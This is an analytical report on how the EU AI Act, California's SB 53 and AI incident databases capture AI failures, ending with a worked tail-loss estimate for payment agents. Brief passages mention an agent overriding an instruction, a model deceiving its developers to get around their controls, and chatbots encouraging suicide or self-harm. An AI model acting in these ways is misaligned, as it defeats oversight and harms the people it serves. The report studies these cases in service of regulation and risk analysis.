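According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident to report it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

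The definition leaves out near misses, because an incident counts only if it leads to harm. The Commission's original 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to harm, but legislators dropped those words. If an agent overrode an instruction and somebody stopped it before it caused harm, its provider would not have to report the incident.

However, the threshold depends on more than size. The item on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious", so a system that unlawfully discriminated against one applicant could meet it even if the financial loss was tiny. A widespread infringement is close to what an insurer would call a common-cause loss. One version of the definition covers the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. Many small harms of this kind shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

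The Act is less clear about how to treat many small financial losses from one defect. If a malfunction takes €10 from each of 100,000 people, a provider could argue that nobody suffered serious harm to property, while a regulator could argue that the total loss of €1 million is serious harm. The Act has no equivalent of the banks' rule on grouping losses by root cause.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a much higher threshold. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Most kinds of incident count only if someone died or was injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialized. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate incidents that each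 caused $5 million in property damage would not meet the financial test, although the damage would total $5 billion.

Yet California does collect one kind of precursor. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The rule excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. California's threshold therefore gives less weight than the EU's to small harms, but more to some of the warning signs of very large ones.

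#### Recording without reporting

Providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. A provider that does this properly will know about its minor failures even if no authority does. Banks' internal loss records work similarly.

The AI Act's version will be harder to use for estimating risk. Providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, whereas banks should have ten years of loss data. A standard template for monitoring plans might have made different providers' data easier to compare, but in July the European Union removed the Commission's power to impose one, to give companies more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

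If the provider of the chatbot in the example had to report each of the 500,000 failures a year individually, and each report took half an hour, it would need about 150 full-time staff to write them. An authority would then have to read the reports, and could easily miss the few that mattered. This is a strong argument against individual reports of minor failures, but a much weaker one against asking for a monthly count of each type, which a computer can produce from the logs.

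### Who adds up the losses?

The Act's high-risk duties apply to each system separately. If a flaw in one model cost the customers of 200 providers €20 million in total, each provider would see only about €100,000 of that loss and might find nothing worth reporting.

The Act addresses this problem through its rules on systemic risk, which put duties on the developer of the shared model. Its definition of systemic risk refers to the model's reach and to harm that can spread at scale through the products built on it. The Commission can also apply these rules to models below the computing threshold. In doing so, it must consider how many people and businesses use the model, and the Act presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

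The effect of these duties depends heavily on how developers carry them out. The developer can test for a flaw before release, but it may not see the losses the flaw causes for customers of 200 other companies. It only has to report serious incidents, so smaller losses can still go unreported by both the developer and those companies.

The EU has made it easier for one body to compare serious incidents across countries and companies. Since July, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has had sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will report serious incidents directly to it. National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident reported to them. The Commission will therefore be able to look for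 common causes, but no rule requires it to add up the losses, and its data will leave out incidents below the serious-incident threshold.

EU product safety law, on which the Act is largely modelled, takes a similar approach. Under guidelines for assessing consumer products, assessors were supposed to rate each hazard separately and use the highest rating for the whole product. A product with ten medium hazards would get the same rating as a product with one.

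### What ranked categories hide

Safety managers often rank risks on a matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because so many different hazards share a cell or a rating.

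Cox also found that a grid can rate hazards less accurately than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose we score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and multiply them to get the risk. A simple grid rates a hazard low if both scores are below 0.5, and medium if only one is above. Suppose also that each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and a low rating. One with scores of 0.7 and 0.05 has a risk of 0.035 and a medium rating. Every hazard in this set that the grid rates low has a higher risk than every hazard it rates medium.

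The bands can also hide very large differences in frequency. Suppose a company defines frequent, minor failures as those that happen more than 100 times a year and cost less than €1,000 each, and rare, severe failures as those that happen less than once a year and cost more than €1 million each.

| Hazard | Failures a year | Cost of each | Rating | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few billing errors | 200 | €10 | Frequent, minor: medium | €2,000 |
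| Mass billing errors | 1 million | €900 | Frequent, minor: medium | €900 million |
| A failed control system | 0.5 | €2 million | Rare, severe: high | €1 million |

The first two hazards have the same rating, although the second costs 450,000 times as much. The third has a higher rating than the second but costs far less, both on average and in a very bad year. If its failures are independent, the 99.9% quantile of its annual loss is €8 million.

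The AI Act sorts systems by lists of uses rather than by a calculated score, as a risk matrix would, but it shares the loss of detail that Cox described. Two CV-screening tools are both high-risk even if one handles 1,000 applications a year and the other handles 50 million. The difference may show up in the more detailed risk assessment that their providers have to carry out, but a system in a lower category doesn't need any such assessment.

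### Can the Commission correct the lists?

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed. *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* requires it to consider how widely people use a system or are likely to use it, how much harm the system has already caused, and whether the harm could affect many people. The Commission would therefore have a legal basis for classifying a system as high-risk on the grounds that it did a little harm to a great many people.

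The existing list covers potential disasters, but it also includes decisions about benefits, credit and jobs, where each mistake may be modest but a system can make many of them. If an authority used an AI system to reclaim welfare payments, as Robodebt did with a simple calculation, that system would be high-risk.

But the Commission can add only uses that fall within one of the eight existing areas, which may rule out most self-help chatbots. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

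The European Commission has also applied the criteria, and one of its decisions supports the charge. It decided that AI cameras that detect traffic offences or monitor crowds pose less risk than the listed uses in law enforcement, mainly because they typically concern administrative offences, which have milder consequences than criminal ones. In its published reasoning, the Commission doesn't mention how many people the cameras affect. If a faulty system wrongly fined 100,000 drivers €50 each, they would lose €5 million in total.

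The Commission declined to add AI systems for independent learning to the high-risk category partly because it had found no incidents involving them. Wanting evidence of harm before imposing costs is reasonable, but providers of systems outside that category have no duty to report incidents, so the evidence for adding a system is unlikely to include minor failures.

However, reports of many separate harms can change the law. The Commission's review found a gap in the prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December close it. The European Union gave "abuse at scale" as one of the reasons for them. Each victim suffers grave harm, so the case shows that the EU responds to frequency when severity is also high, but not how it would respond to a million small losses.

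### Should regulators assess scenarios instead?

In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues argued that a 2023 draft of the Act could overestimate or underestimate risks because its categories depended on broad fields of use. They proposed applying the four categories to scenarios, so that the same system could be high-risk in one situation and minimal-risk in another.

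The method comes from research on climate change. An assessor would consider the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, how people respond, and how these factors interact. The assessor would also weigh the benefit of each restriction against the harm it does to other rights and values. For the customer-service chatbot, the method could distinguish a version that only drafts replies for staff from one that issues refunds to millions of people by itself.

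This would handle popular systems in light categories better than the current lists do, because exposure is part of the assessment. It would also take more work and be less predictable. A company can look up whether recruitment is on a list, but two competent assessors might choose different scenarios for the same chatbot. Even the lists are hard to apply. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

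Novelli and colleagues welcomed a change in the 2023 draft that made classification less automatic by requiring a "significant risk". The exemption for Annex III systems in the final Act has a similar effect. It lets a provider take a harmless system out of the high-risk category, but no equivalent provision brings in an unlisted system that turns out to be harmful.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers concludes that important parts of the final Act are not truly risk-based. He finds that legislators chose the categories through political compromise, with little evidence about actual harm and without properly weighing risks against benefits. The computing threshold for systemic risk has the same weakness, because a model's risk also depends on how people use it, and smaller models can be just as risky.

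Some of Ebers's criticisms support the charge that tiered rules give frequent minor failures too little weight. Ebers objects to the sharp divide between high-risk systems and the largely unregulated ones below them, citing health software that isn't legally a medical device but can still affect patients. But many of the other complaints are about too much regulation. For example, tools that find duplicate records can count as high-risk because of the sector they are used in, unless the provider shows that they qualify for the exemption. Some of the gaps Ebers identifies also concern severe harm, since the Act doesn't cover military AI and leaves self-driving vehicles mostly to other laws.

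Ebers also objects to adding up harms at all. Analysts who measure risk across a whole society may accept severe harm to a few people because the average harm is low. A breach of a fundamental right is unlawful whether it happens once or a million times, so a total shouldn't replace the protection of individuals. A regulator could still use a total to decide which systems to inspect first.

Ebers thinks the Commission can fix much of this without rewriting the Act, by using guidelines and its power to amend the lists. That seems right for uses within the eight areas. These tools wouldn't help with near misses, because the Act itself defines a serious incident.

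### Is the underweighting systematic?

The claim that tiered rules systematically give minor failures too little weight is based on how the rules are written. Testing it would require estimating the total harm from each of many AI systems and checking whether the rules set lighter duties for systems with frequent small failures than for systems that do equal harm in a few large ones. Nobody appears to have done this, and the EU's high-risk rules haven't yet applied to anyone.

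The European Commission's review comes closest to a test. It sorted 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws, and about 10% probably fell under Annex I. The Commission looked more closely at around 30%, and about a third of those, or roughly 380 incidents, were in the areas covered by Annex III. A "considerable number" of these 380 did not clearly match a listed use, and many of the unmatched incidents involved political disinformation.

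These figures show that the lists miss some incidents, but not whether they miss the minor ones in particular. The Commission counted reports and did not estimate severity or total losses. Most of the incidents came from media coverage, and the summaries were often too short to classify with confidence. The Commission also set aside incidents that posed only a hypothetical risk, some of which may have been useful warnings.

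The claim that tiered rules underweight frequent minor failures has the most support in the legal text for widely used systems outside the high-risk category, whose providers don't have to measure, report or add up such failures. The support is weaker for high-risk systems, which providers must monitor, and for general-purpose models, where the rules take account of reach. The mistakes that Ebers identifies also go in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent tendency to underweight minor failures.

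Two other gaps are more serious for the risk of a very large loss. Providers don't have to report near misses, and a shared fault can spread losses across so many providers that none of them has a serious incident to report.

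## What do AI incident databases record, and what is missing?

AI incident databases record what went wrong, which organisations were involved and what kind of harm followed, usually based on news reports. They rarely record how much money anyone lost, and they don't record how heavily people were using the system, but anyone estimating the cost of a very bad year needs both figures.

### The four databases

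The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes reports, mostly news articles, from the public, and its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also relies on human editors. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to cluster news articles. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity ratings to the AIID's incidents and collects none of its own, so adding the two totals would count most incidents twice.

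| Database | How it gets incidents | Recent size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and human editors | 1,200 incidents from 5,300 reports (October 2025) |
| AIAAIC | Human editors | 2,872 incidents together with the AIID (September 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Software that clusters news articles | 6,129 incidents found in neither of the other two (September 2026) |
| MIT tracker | From the AIID | 1,498 incidents (June 2026) |

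The September figures come from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings. It merges three of the databases, which together list 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. About two-thirds appeared only in the OECD monitor, so any count depends heavily on the choice of database.

The databases also define incidents differently. The OECD monitor covers hazards, including near misses, as well as incidents. The AIID includes some cases in which an AI system nearly caused harm, and AIAAIC includes controversies. To make the records comparable, Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to discard OECD reports in which nobody suffered harm or AI played no part. They then used the model to match records of the same event, leaving uncertain matches separate because a wrong match would erase an incident. The total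 of 9,001 may therefore include some duplicates.

About 43% of these incidents involve malicious use of AI, such as fraud with fake videos. Only 13% fall under failures and limitations of AI systems. Anyone estimating how often AI agents malfunction would have to exclude much of the collection.

### How the MIT tracker rates severity

The MIT tracker is the only one of the four that rates the severity of every incident on a numerical scale. It covers ten types of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each type gets three ratings from 0 to 5, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

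The ratings are ranks, not measurements. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nothing in the scale makes it twice as bad.

Most ratings are very low. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, and only ten have a rating of 5. The average direct rating, which we can work out from their published index, ranges from 1.0 for environmental harm to about 1.7 for malicious content.

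A rating of 1 often seems to mean no harm of that type at all. For example, a 2018 incident that hurt the passengers and crew of a plane has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for malicious content, which presumably played no part. So the 78% figure doesn't show that most AI incidents cause small financial losses, because many of them may have caused none.

The tracker uses a language model to classify incidents, and Giudici and colleagues don't compare its severity ratings with human ones. The closest evidence is from Allmendinger and colleagues, who checked their language model against a person on 100 incidents, but for other labels, such as the type of risk, who suffered the harm and which company supplied the system. Agreement was 0.92, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Severity is probably harder to judge than any of these labels. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici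 and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the AIID's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings.

### What would a frequency-severity model need?

Banks' loss records contain most of the fields that the loss distribution approach requires. This table shows how far AI incident databases have got.

| A model needs | The databases have | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The size of each loss | Types of harm; ranked ratings in the MIT tracker | The amount lost and any money recovered |
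| Exposure | Nothing for most systems | Users, tasks or miles |
| The date of the event | A start date for about half of incidents | The date of harm for the rest |
| Completeness above a threshold | No known threshold | The share of incidents that never appear |
| Links between related events | Grouped reports; often the names of the companies involved | The model version and the shared fault |
| The number of harms in each event | Fields for the number of people in the MIT tracker | A consistent count |

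Some of the news reports include amounts of money, which a patient analyst could extract. Companies' own filings add little. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and must disclose risks that matter to investors. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents in their filings.

As with bank losses, an incident may enter the records long after the harm. The merged records give a start date for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Among incidents with both a start date and a database date, the database date is a median of 117 days later, and at least 485 days later for a quarter of them.

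The rules for grouping incidents can also hide a common cause. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a continuing episode as one incident but count the same harm by different organisations separately. If one faulty model update hit ten companies, it would probably appear as ten incidents. Their data include the supplier of the failed component when the reports identify it, which could help an analyst link such incidents. But in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, the records list no company that supplied or ran the system.

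A single entry can also cover a very large number of harms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged US users to commit suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024, the model found two entries, each describing one case. For 2025, it found 12 entries, which it estimated to contain between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The number of entries therefore grew sixfold, while the estimated number of cases grew at least 5,000-fold. Almost all of the 2025 cases came from entries about large groups of users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI.

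A company statement about many users can reveal harms that were already occurring, so the increase doesn't mean chatbots became 5,000 times as dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower limit on total harm.

Exposure is the hardest field to fill, since companies rarely publish how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. Researchers sometimes use a substitute for exposure. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, measured by users' clicks of approval. Between February and September 2025 the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period studied. After adjustment for the tools' popularity and for media attention, the rate was close to its long-term average. But popularity on GitHub is a poor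 measure of how many deepfakes people make, so the adjusted rate could be badly wrong.

### How well do news reports track self-driving car collisions?

Self-driving cars in California allow a rare test of news-based records. Companies that test these vehicles on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 AIID incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 media reports.

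The AIID's record is sparse, with no incidents in 57% of the months and never more than four in one month. California, by contrast, received up to 22 collision reports in a month, and 793 in total from 2019 onwards.

Media reports appeared an average of 170 days after an incident, but a few very late reports account for much of this delay. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies that half of all reports appear within about 17 days. Delays also vary by subject, and the median for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day.

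The monthly incident counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

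Incident counts in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can rise because of media coverage even when there are fewer accidents. The clearest example is Cruise, a self-driving car company. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise suspended operations and took hundreds of cars off the road. Its collisions in the California records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but self-driving car incidents in the AIID rose because the story attracted so much coverage. An analyst using only the AIID would have thought the danger from self-driving cars was growing.

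The news-based rate was also far too low. The state's mileage data cover 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024, and the AIID has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. If the mandatory reports were spread evenly over time, they would imply about 20 collisions per million miles, roughly 12 times the AIID rate.

This comparison is a little unfair to the AIID, which isn't presented as a complete list of collisions. Its 75 incidents come from several states, and some involve Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, or a navigation app that sent drivers towards a wildfire. Sparse data also limit how high the correlation could be. If there were ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered a random 8% of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The actual correlation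 is 0.12, so sparse data are unlikely to explain all of the mismatch.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explains how many incidents the AIID recorded. The number of incidents was roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

They are more optimistic about human experts, who could identify from the AIID's reports when Waymo and Cruise began driving in California and when Cruise stopped. Those dates would help someone who needs to know where exposure has changed, but they don't give a collision rate.

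#### Are 96% of the incidents really minor?

The severity ratings for the same 75 incidents look reassuring.

| Rating | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 33 | 44% |
| Minor | 39 | 52% |
| Substantial | 3 | 4% |
| Severe | 0 | 0% |

But these ratings measure the effect on national security. The incidents include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, and neither is rated "severe". One of the three "substantial" incidents is about allegations that Tesla misdescribed its software. The 96% figure therefore can't be used as the share of self-driving car incidents that cause little physical harm.

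Abraham and colleagues recommend a standard crash scale like the one US police use, which runs from property damage to death. With such a scale, the ratings could at least distinguish a scratched bumper from a fatal collision.

### Why do minor incidents go missing first?

A journalist is more likely to write about an AI failure that kills someone than about one that costs a customer $10. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or widely spread harms.

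To see how much this can distort the record, suppose AI systems cause losses of four sizes, and the losses of each size total $100 million a year.

| Cost of each incident | Incidents a year | Chance of news coverage | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 million | 0.001% | 10 |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| $1 million | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| $100 million | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Incidents that cost at least $1 million make up 41% of the database but one in 10,000 of all actual incidents. The average recorded loss is about $1.4 million, while the true average is just under $400. The smallest incidents cause a quarter of all the damage but account for $1,000 of the database's total.

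The distortion also makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose a company's losses above $100,000 follow a Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5. Journalists cover 10% of losses of $100,000, and the chance of coverage rises with the square root of the loss until it reaches 100% at $10 million. The recorded losses will look like a Pareto distribution with ξ of about 0.67.

| Measure | True value | Estimate from news coverage |
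|---|---|---|
| Losses a year above $100,000 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Average annual loss | $2 million | $400,000 |
| 99.9% quantile of annual loss | $10 million | $12 million |
| 99.99% quantile of annual loss | $32 million | $56 million |

(The quantiles use the single-loss approximation.) An analyst who used the recorded losses without correction would underestimate the average annual loss by a factor of five but overestimate the extreme quantiles. The 99.9% quantile estimate is close only because two errors happen to offset each other: the database has too few losses, and their tail appears too heavy.

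Banks also leave out losses below a reporting threshold, but they know what the threshold is. News coverage has no fixed cut-off, and the chance that an incident is covered changes with public interest in AI. Correcting for the missing incidents requires estimating that chance as well as the losses.

An incident can be newsworthy without being severe. A chatbot's silly answer can make headlines because it is funny or new, and a robotaxi's minor collision gets more attention than a human driver's. Databases therefore contain many trivial incidents, even though they miss most of them. Coverage also favours large companies that operate in English, so databases may record a large firm's embarrassing failure but miss a small firm's costly one.

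### What can ranked severities show?

Without money amounts, researchers can still compare the ranks of different types of harm. Vei and colleagues proposed the AI Harmonics index, or AIH, for this purpose. Number the severity levels from 1 to M, with M the worst. The index is the area under a curve built from the share of incidents at each level, and it simplifies to

AIH = (average level − 0.5) / M

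A value near 1 means that most incidents are close to the top of the scale.

One study first applied its index to 816 expert annotations of AIAAIC incidents. The annotations had no severity levels, so the study ranked nine groups of victims instead, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. Political and economic harms had the highest index, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Financial and business harms had the lowest, at 0.51.

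This ranking depends on who is harmed, not how badly. Under the chosen order, a worker's death counts as less severe than a false claim that misleads the public. Vei and colleagues describe the order as illustrative and invite users to choose their own.

They also tested how stable the results were. Swapping neighbouring groups up to five times hardly changed the ranking, and the highest and lowest categories stayed in place when they deleted 80% of the annotations at random. Both tests are fairly easy to pass. Reversing the whole order of groups would flip the ranking, because every index would become one minus its old value. Random deletion is also very different from the gaps in news coverage, which is more likely to leave out minor incidents.

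Averaging the levels treats each step between them as equal, although Vei and colleagues present the index as using only their order. On the MIT scale, a type of harm with half its incidents at 1 and half at 5 would get the same index as one with every incident at 3, but the first is much worse to someone worried about disasters.

#### Two indices, opposite rankings

Giudici and colleagues calculated the index for the MIT tracker's ten types of harm. They also calculated Gini indices, which economists normally use to measure income inequality. Here the indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread over ratings 1 to 5, with the direct, indirect and inferred ratings considered together. The table shows one of these indices, the volume-Gini.

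| Type of harm | Average direct rating | AI Harmonics index, direct harm | Volume-Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 0.359 | 0.499 |
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 0.316 | 0.525 |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 0.311 | 0.537 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 0.306 | 0.542 |
| Differential treatment | 1.33 | 0.305 | 0.554 |
| Democracy | 1.14 | 0.274 | 0.600 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 0.273 | 0.626 |
| Property | 1.06 | 0.260 | 0.643 |
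| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 0.251 | 0.656 |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.658 |

Ranking the types of harm by average rating gives the exact reverse of ranking them by Gini index. Environmental harm has the lowest average rating but the highest Gini index, because nearly every incident has an environmental rating of 1. The Gini calculation does not use the order of the ratings, so the result would be the same if nearly every incident had a rating of 5.

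Giudici and colleagues say that a high Gini index doesn't mean greater severity, but they suggest that harms with high values may deserve closer examination when regulators set priorities. That suggestion is hard to justify if a rating of 1 usually means that an incident caused no environmental harm. The AI Harmonics ranking is more useful, but it averages over every incident in the database. Physical harm ranks seventh because most AI incidents don't physically hurt anyone, not because the injuries are mild.

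#### Why neither index gives a tail probability

A tail probability depends on how many incidents occur in a period, but both indices use only the share of incidents at each rating. If every kind of incident became ten times as common next year, neither index would change, even though the danger would rise sharply.

Ten of the tracker's 1,498 incidents, or about one in 150, have the top rating of 5 for direct financial harm. That is a share of recorded incidents only, and nobody knows how many others there were or how much AI use produced them. With complete records and a measure of use, an analyst could use the ratings to estimate how often incidents rated 5 occur, but not how much they would cost, because the scale has no higher rating for far larger losses.

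## How could a tail estimate be built from AI incident data?

Suppose a company uses AI agents to check invoices and pay suppliers, and wants to know how much the agents' mistakes could cost it in a very bad year. The figures in this example are invented. The company estimates the 99% quantile of its annual loss because its records are too short to support the 99.9% quantile that banks use.

### Which incidents belong together?

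The company must first define a class of deployments in which the same things can go wrong. An agent that can pay suppliers belongs in a different class from a chatbot that answers their questions, even if both run on the same model, because the chatbot can't send money to the wrong account.

The company then needs a measure of exposure for that class. Trout and colleagues report that insurers typically use a company's size or revenue, which can be the same for a firm with one internal summarising tool and a firm with many customer-service agents. They prefer to measure AI use directly, for example by the number of calls to a model. Model providers could also supply records of how often an agent takes high-impact actions, such as moving money. For this company, the number of payments is the best measure, because an error in reading an invoice loses no money until somebody pays it.

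The agents make 10 million payments in a year, and the company records 2,000 incidents. That is 200 recorded incidents per million payments.

### How many incidents are missing?

Incidents can be missing because they fell below the reporting threshold or because nobody reported them. If n is the number of recorded incidents, H the threshold, F(H) the share of incidents that cost less than H, and c the share of the others that reach the records, the true number is

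λ = n / (c × (1 − F(H)))

The company's threshold is $1,000. To estimate c, its staff check a random 1.5% of the year's payments and find 50 incidents that cost at least $1,000. Only 30 of these are in the records, so c is 60%. To estimate F(H), the company fits a severity curve to the recorded losses and extends it below the threshold. The curve implies that a third of all incidents cost less than $1,000. The true number is therefore 2,000 / (0.6 × 2/3), or 5,000, and the records capture 40% of incidents overall.

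This figure is uncertain because the check found only 50 incidents. The 95% range for c runs from about 46% to 74%, which gives a total of 4,100 to 6,500 incidents. The severity curve could also be wrong below the threshold, where there are no data. If half of all incidents cost less than $1,000, the total would be about 6,700. But the extra 1,700 incidents would together cost less than $1.7 million, so this error would affect the estimated number of incidents much more than the estimated losses.

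In practice, the chance of recording an incident usually varies with its size. If c(x) is that chance for a loss of x, and f(x) is the true severity density, the recorded losses have the density

g(x) = c(x)f(x) / ∫c(t)f(t)dt

The analyst chooses the f that makes the recorded losses most likely. A reporting threshold is the special case in which c(x) is zero below H and constant above it. When c(x) is the same at every size, it cancels out, so the recorded losses have the same distribution as all losses and only their number needs correcting.

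### What did each incident cost?

The company can calculate the cost of most incidents from refunds, duplicate payments and legal bills. For cases that are still open, it needs an estimate that it updates later. Trout and colleagues suggest using the cost of similar incidents without AI when there is little data on AI losses. For example, the legal cost of a chatbot reproducing copyrighted text should be similar to that of an employee doing the same.

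Suppose the agents also wrongly accused 300 suppliers of fraud. These accusations have no set price. At $1,000 each, they add $300,000 to total losses, but at $150,000 each, they add $45 million and all 300 belong in the tail. The choice of price would affect the tail estimate more than the choice of statistical method. The rest of the example leaves these accusations out.

### Fitting the ordinary and the large losses

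The simplest way to correct the records is to divide the number of losses of each size by 40%. The company recorded 20 losses above $100,000, so this gives 50 large losses among the 5,000 incidents. The other 4,950 cost an average of $8,000, or about $40 million in total.

The ordinary losses are numerous, so almost any sensible curve will give about the same total for them. For the large losses, the company fits a generalised Pareto distribution above $100,000, with a scale β of $100,000. The single-loss approximation then estimates the 99% quantile as

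Q ≈ $100,000 + (β/ξ) × ((50/0.01)^ξ − 1)

| Shape ξ | Single-loss estimate of the 99% quantile |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | $28 million |
| 0.8 | $114 million |
| 1.0 | $500 million |

One huge loss costs less than a normal year's small incidents at ξ = 0.6, but more than 12 times as much at ξ = 1.0. The highest estimate is 18 times the lowest. At the 99.9% quantile, the gap would be much wider, from $110 million to $5 billion.

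The company can't tell from 20 recorded losses which row of the table is right. When the scale is also unknown, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n losses. With 20 losses and a true ξ of 0.8, that is 0.4, so the 95% range for the estimate runs from about zero to 1.6. The table's narrower range, 0.6 to 1.0, is an assumption for now, because the company would need about 320 recorded large losses to estimate ξ that precisely, and recording them would take 16 years.

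### Why one capture rate inflates the tail

The figure of 50 large losses is probably too high. The 40% capture rate is an average over all sizes, and it is low partly because incidents below $1,000 never reach the records. Somebody in the finance department is likely to notice a loss above $100,000. If the records capture 90% of large losses, the true number is about 22.

This lowers the single-loss estimate from $28 million to $17 million at ξ = 0.6, from $114 million to $59 million at ξ = 0.8, and from $500 million to $222 million at ξ = 1.0. Using one capture rate for all sizes inflates the estimate by a factor of about (0.9/0.4)^ξ, which is larger for heavier tails. The total from small incidents hardly changes.

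If, even among large losses, the bigger ones are more likely to be recorded, as happens with news coverage, the fitted ξ will be too high as well. A company's own records could make it too low if its lawyers keep the worst cases out of the database.

To find out which large losses are missing from its incident records, the company would do better to go through its insurance claims, legal files and supplier disputes for the whole year than to check payments at random. A random 1.5% sample of payments would contain, on average, less than one loss above $100,000, which is too few to settle the question.

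### Adding faults that hit everyone at once

So far, the estimate treats incidents as independent. A year of ordinary records may contain no serious shared fault, so the company has to add one as a scenario.

Research by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, can help an analyst choose a scenario. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that reliance on a few foundation models is the clearest new way for losses to hit many insured companies together. Their comparison is based on what insurers say publicly about their cover, not on claims paid, so it can't be used to estimate the scenario's probability.

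Suppose a faulty model update makes 10% of payments go wrong for a week. The agents make about 192,000 payments a week, so this causes 19,200 incidents. At $8,000 each, they cost about $154 million.

The probability has to come from judgement about each step. Touzet and colleagues recommend setting out the path from hazard to harm first, so that the estimates can reflect how the steps are linked. For this company, the experts might put the chance of such an update at 20% a year, the chance that testing misses it at 50%, and the chance that nobody stops it for a week at 20%. Multiplying these gives 2% a year. But the experts have to estimate the last figure on the assumption that testing has already failed. If testing and monitoring check for the same symptoms, an update that gets past one will probably get past the other. Raising the last figure to 60% for this reason would triple the result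 to 6%.

### Reporting a range

The table gives approximate 99% quantiles for the company's total annual loss, including the small incidents.

| Shape ξ | 50 large losses | 22 large losses | 22 large losses and a 2% chance of the faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $85 million | $64 million | $200 million |
| 0.8 | $180 million | $110 million | $205 million |
| 1.0 | $580 million | $280 million | $290 million |

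The faulty update triples the estimate at ξ = 0.6 but barely changes it at ξ = 1.0, where a single independent loss is already bigger. If the chance of the update were 0.5% a year instead of 2%, the estimate at ξ = 0.6 would rise only from $64 million to about $73 million. So the company should focus on estimating the chance of a shared fault if the tail is fairly light, but the shape of the severity curve matters more if the tail is heavy.

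A single number would hide this, so the company should report the last two columns and the assumptions behind each. It should also say that the range for ξ could be wrong. At ξ = 1.2, with 22 large losses a year, the single-loss estimate is about $865 million.

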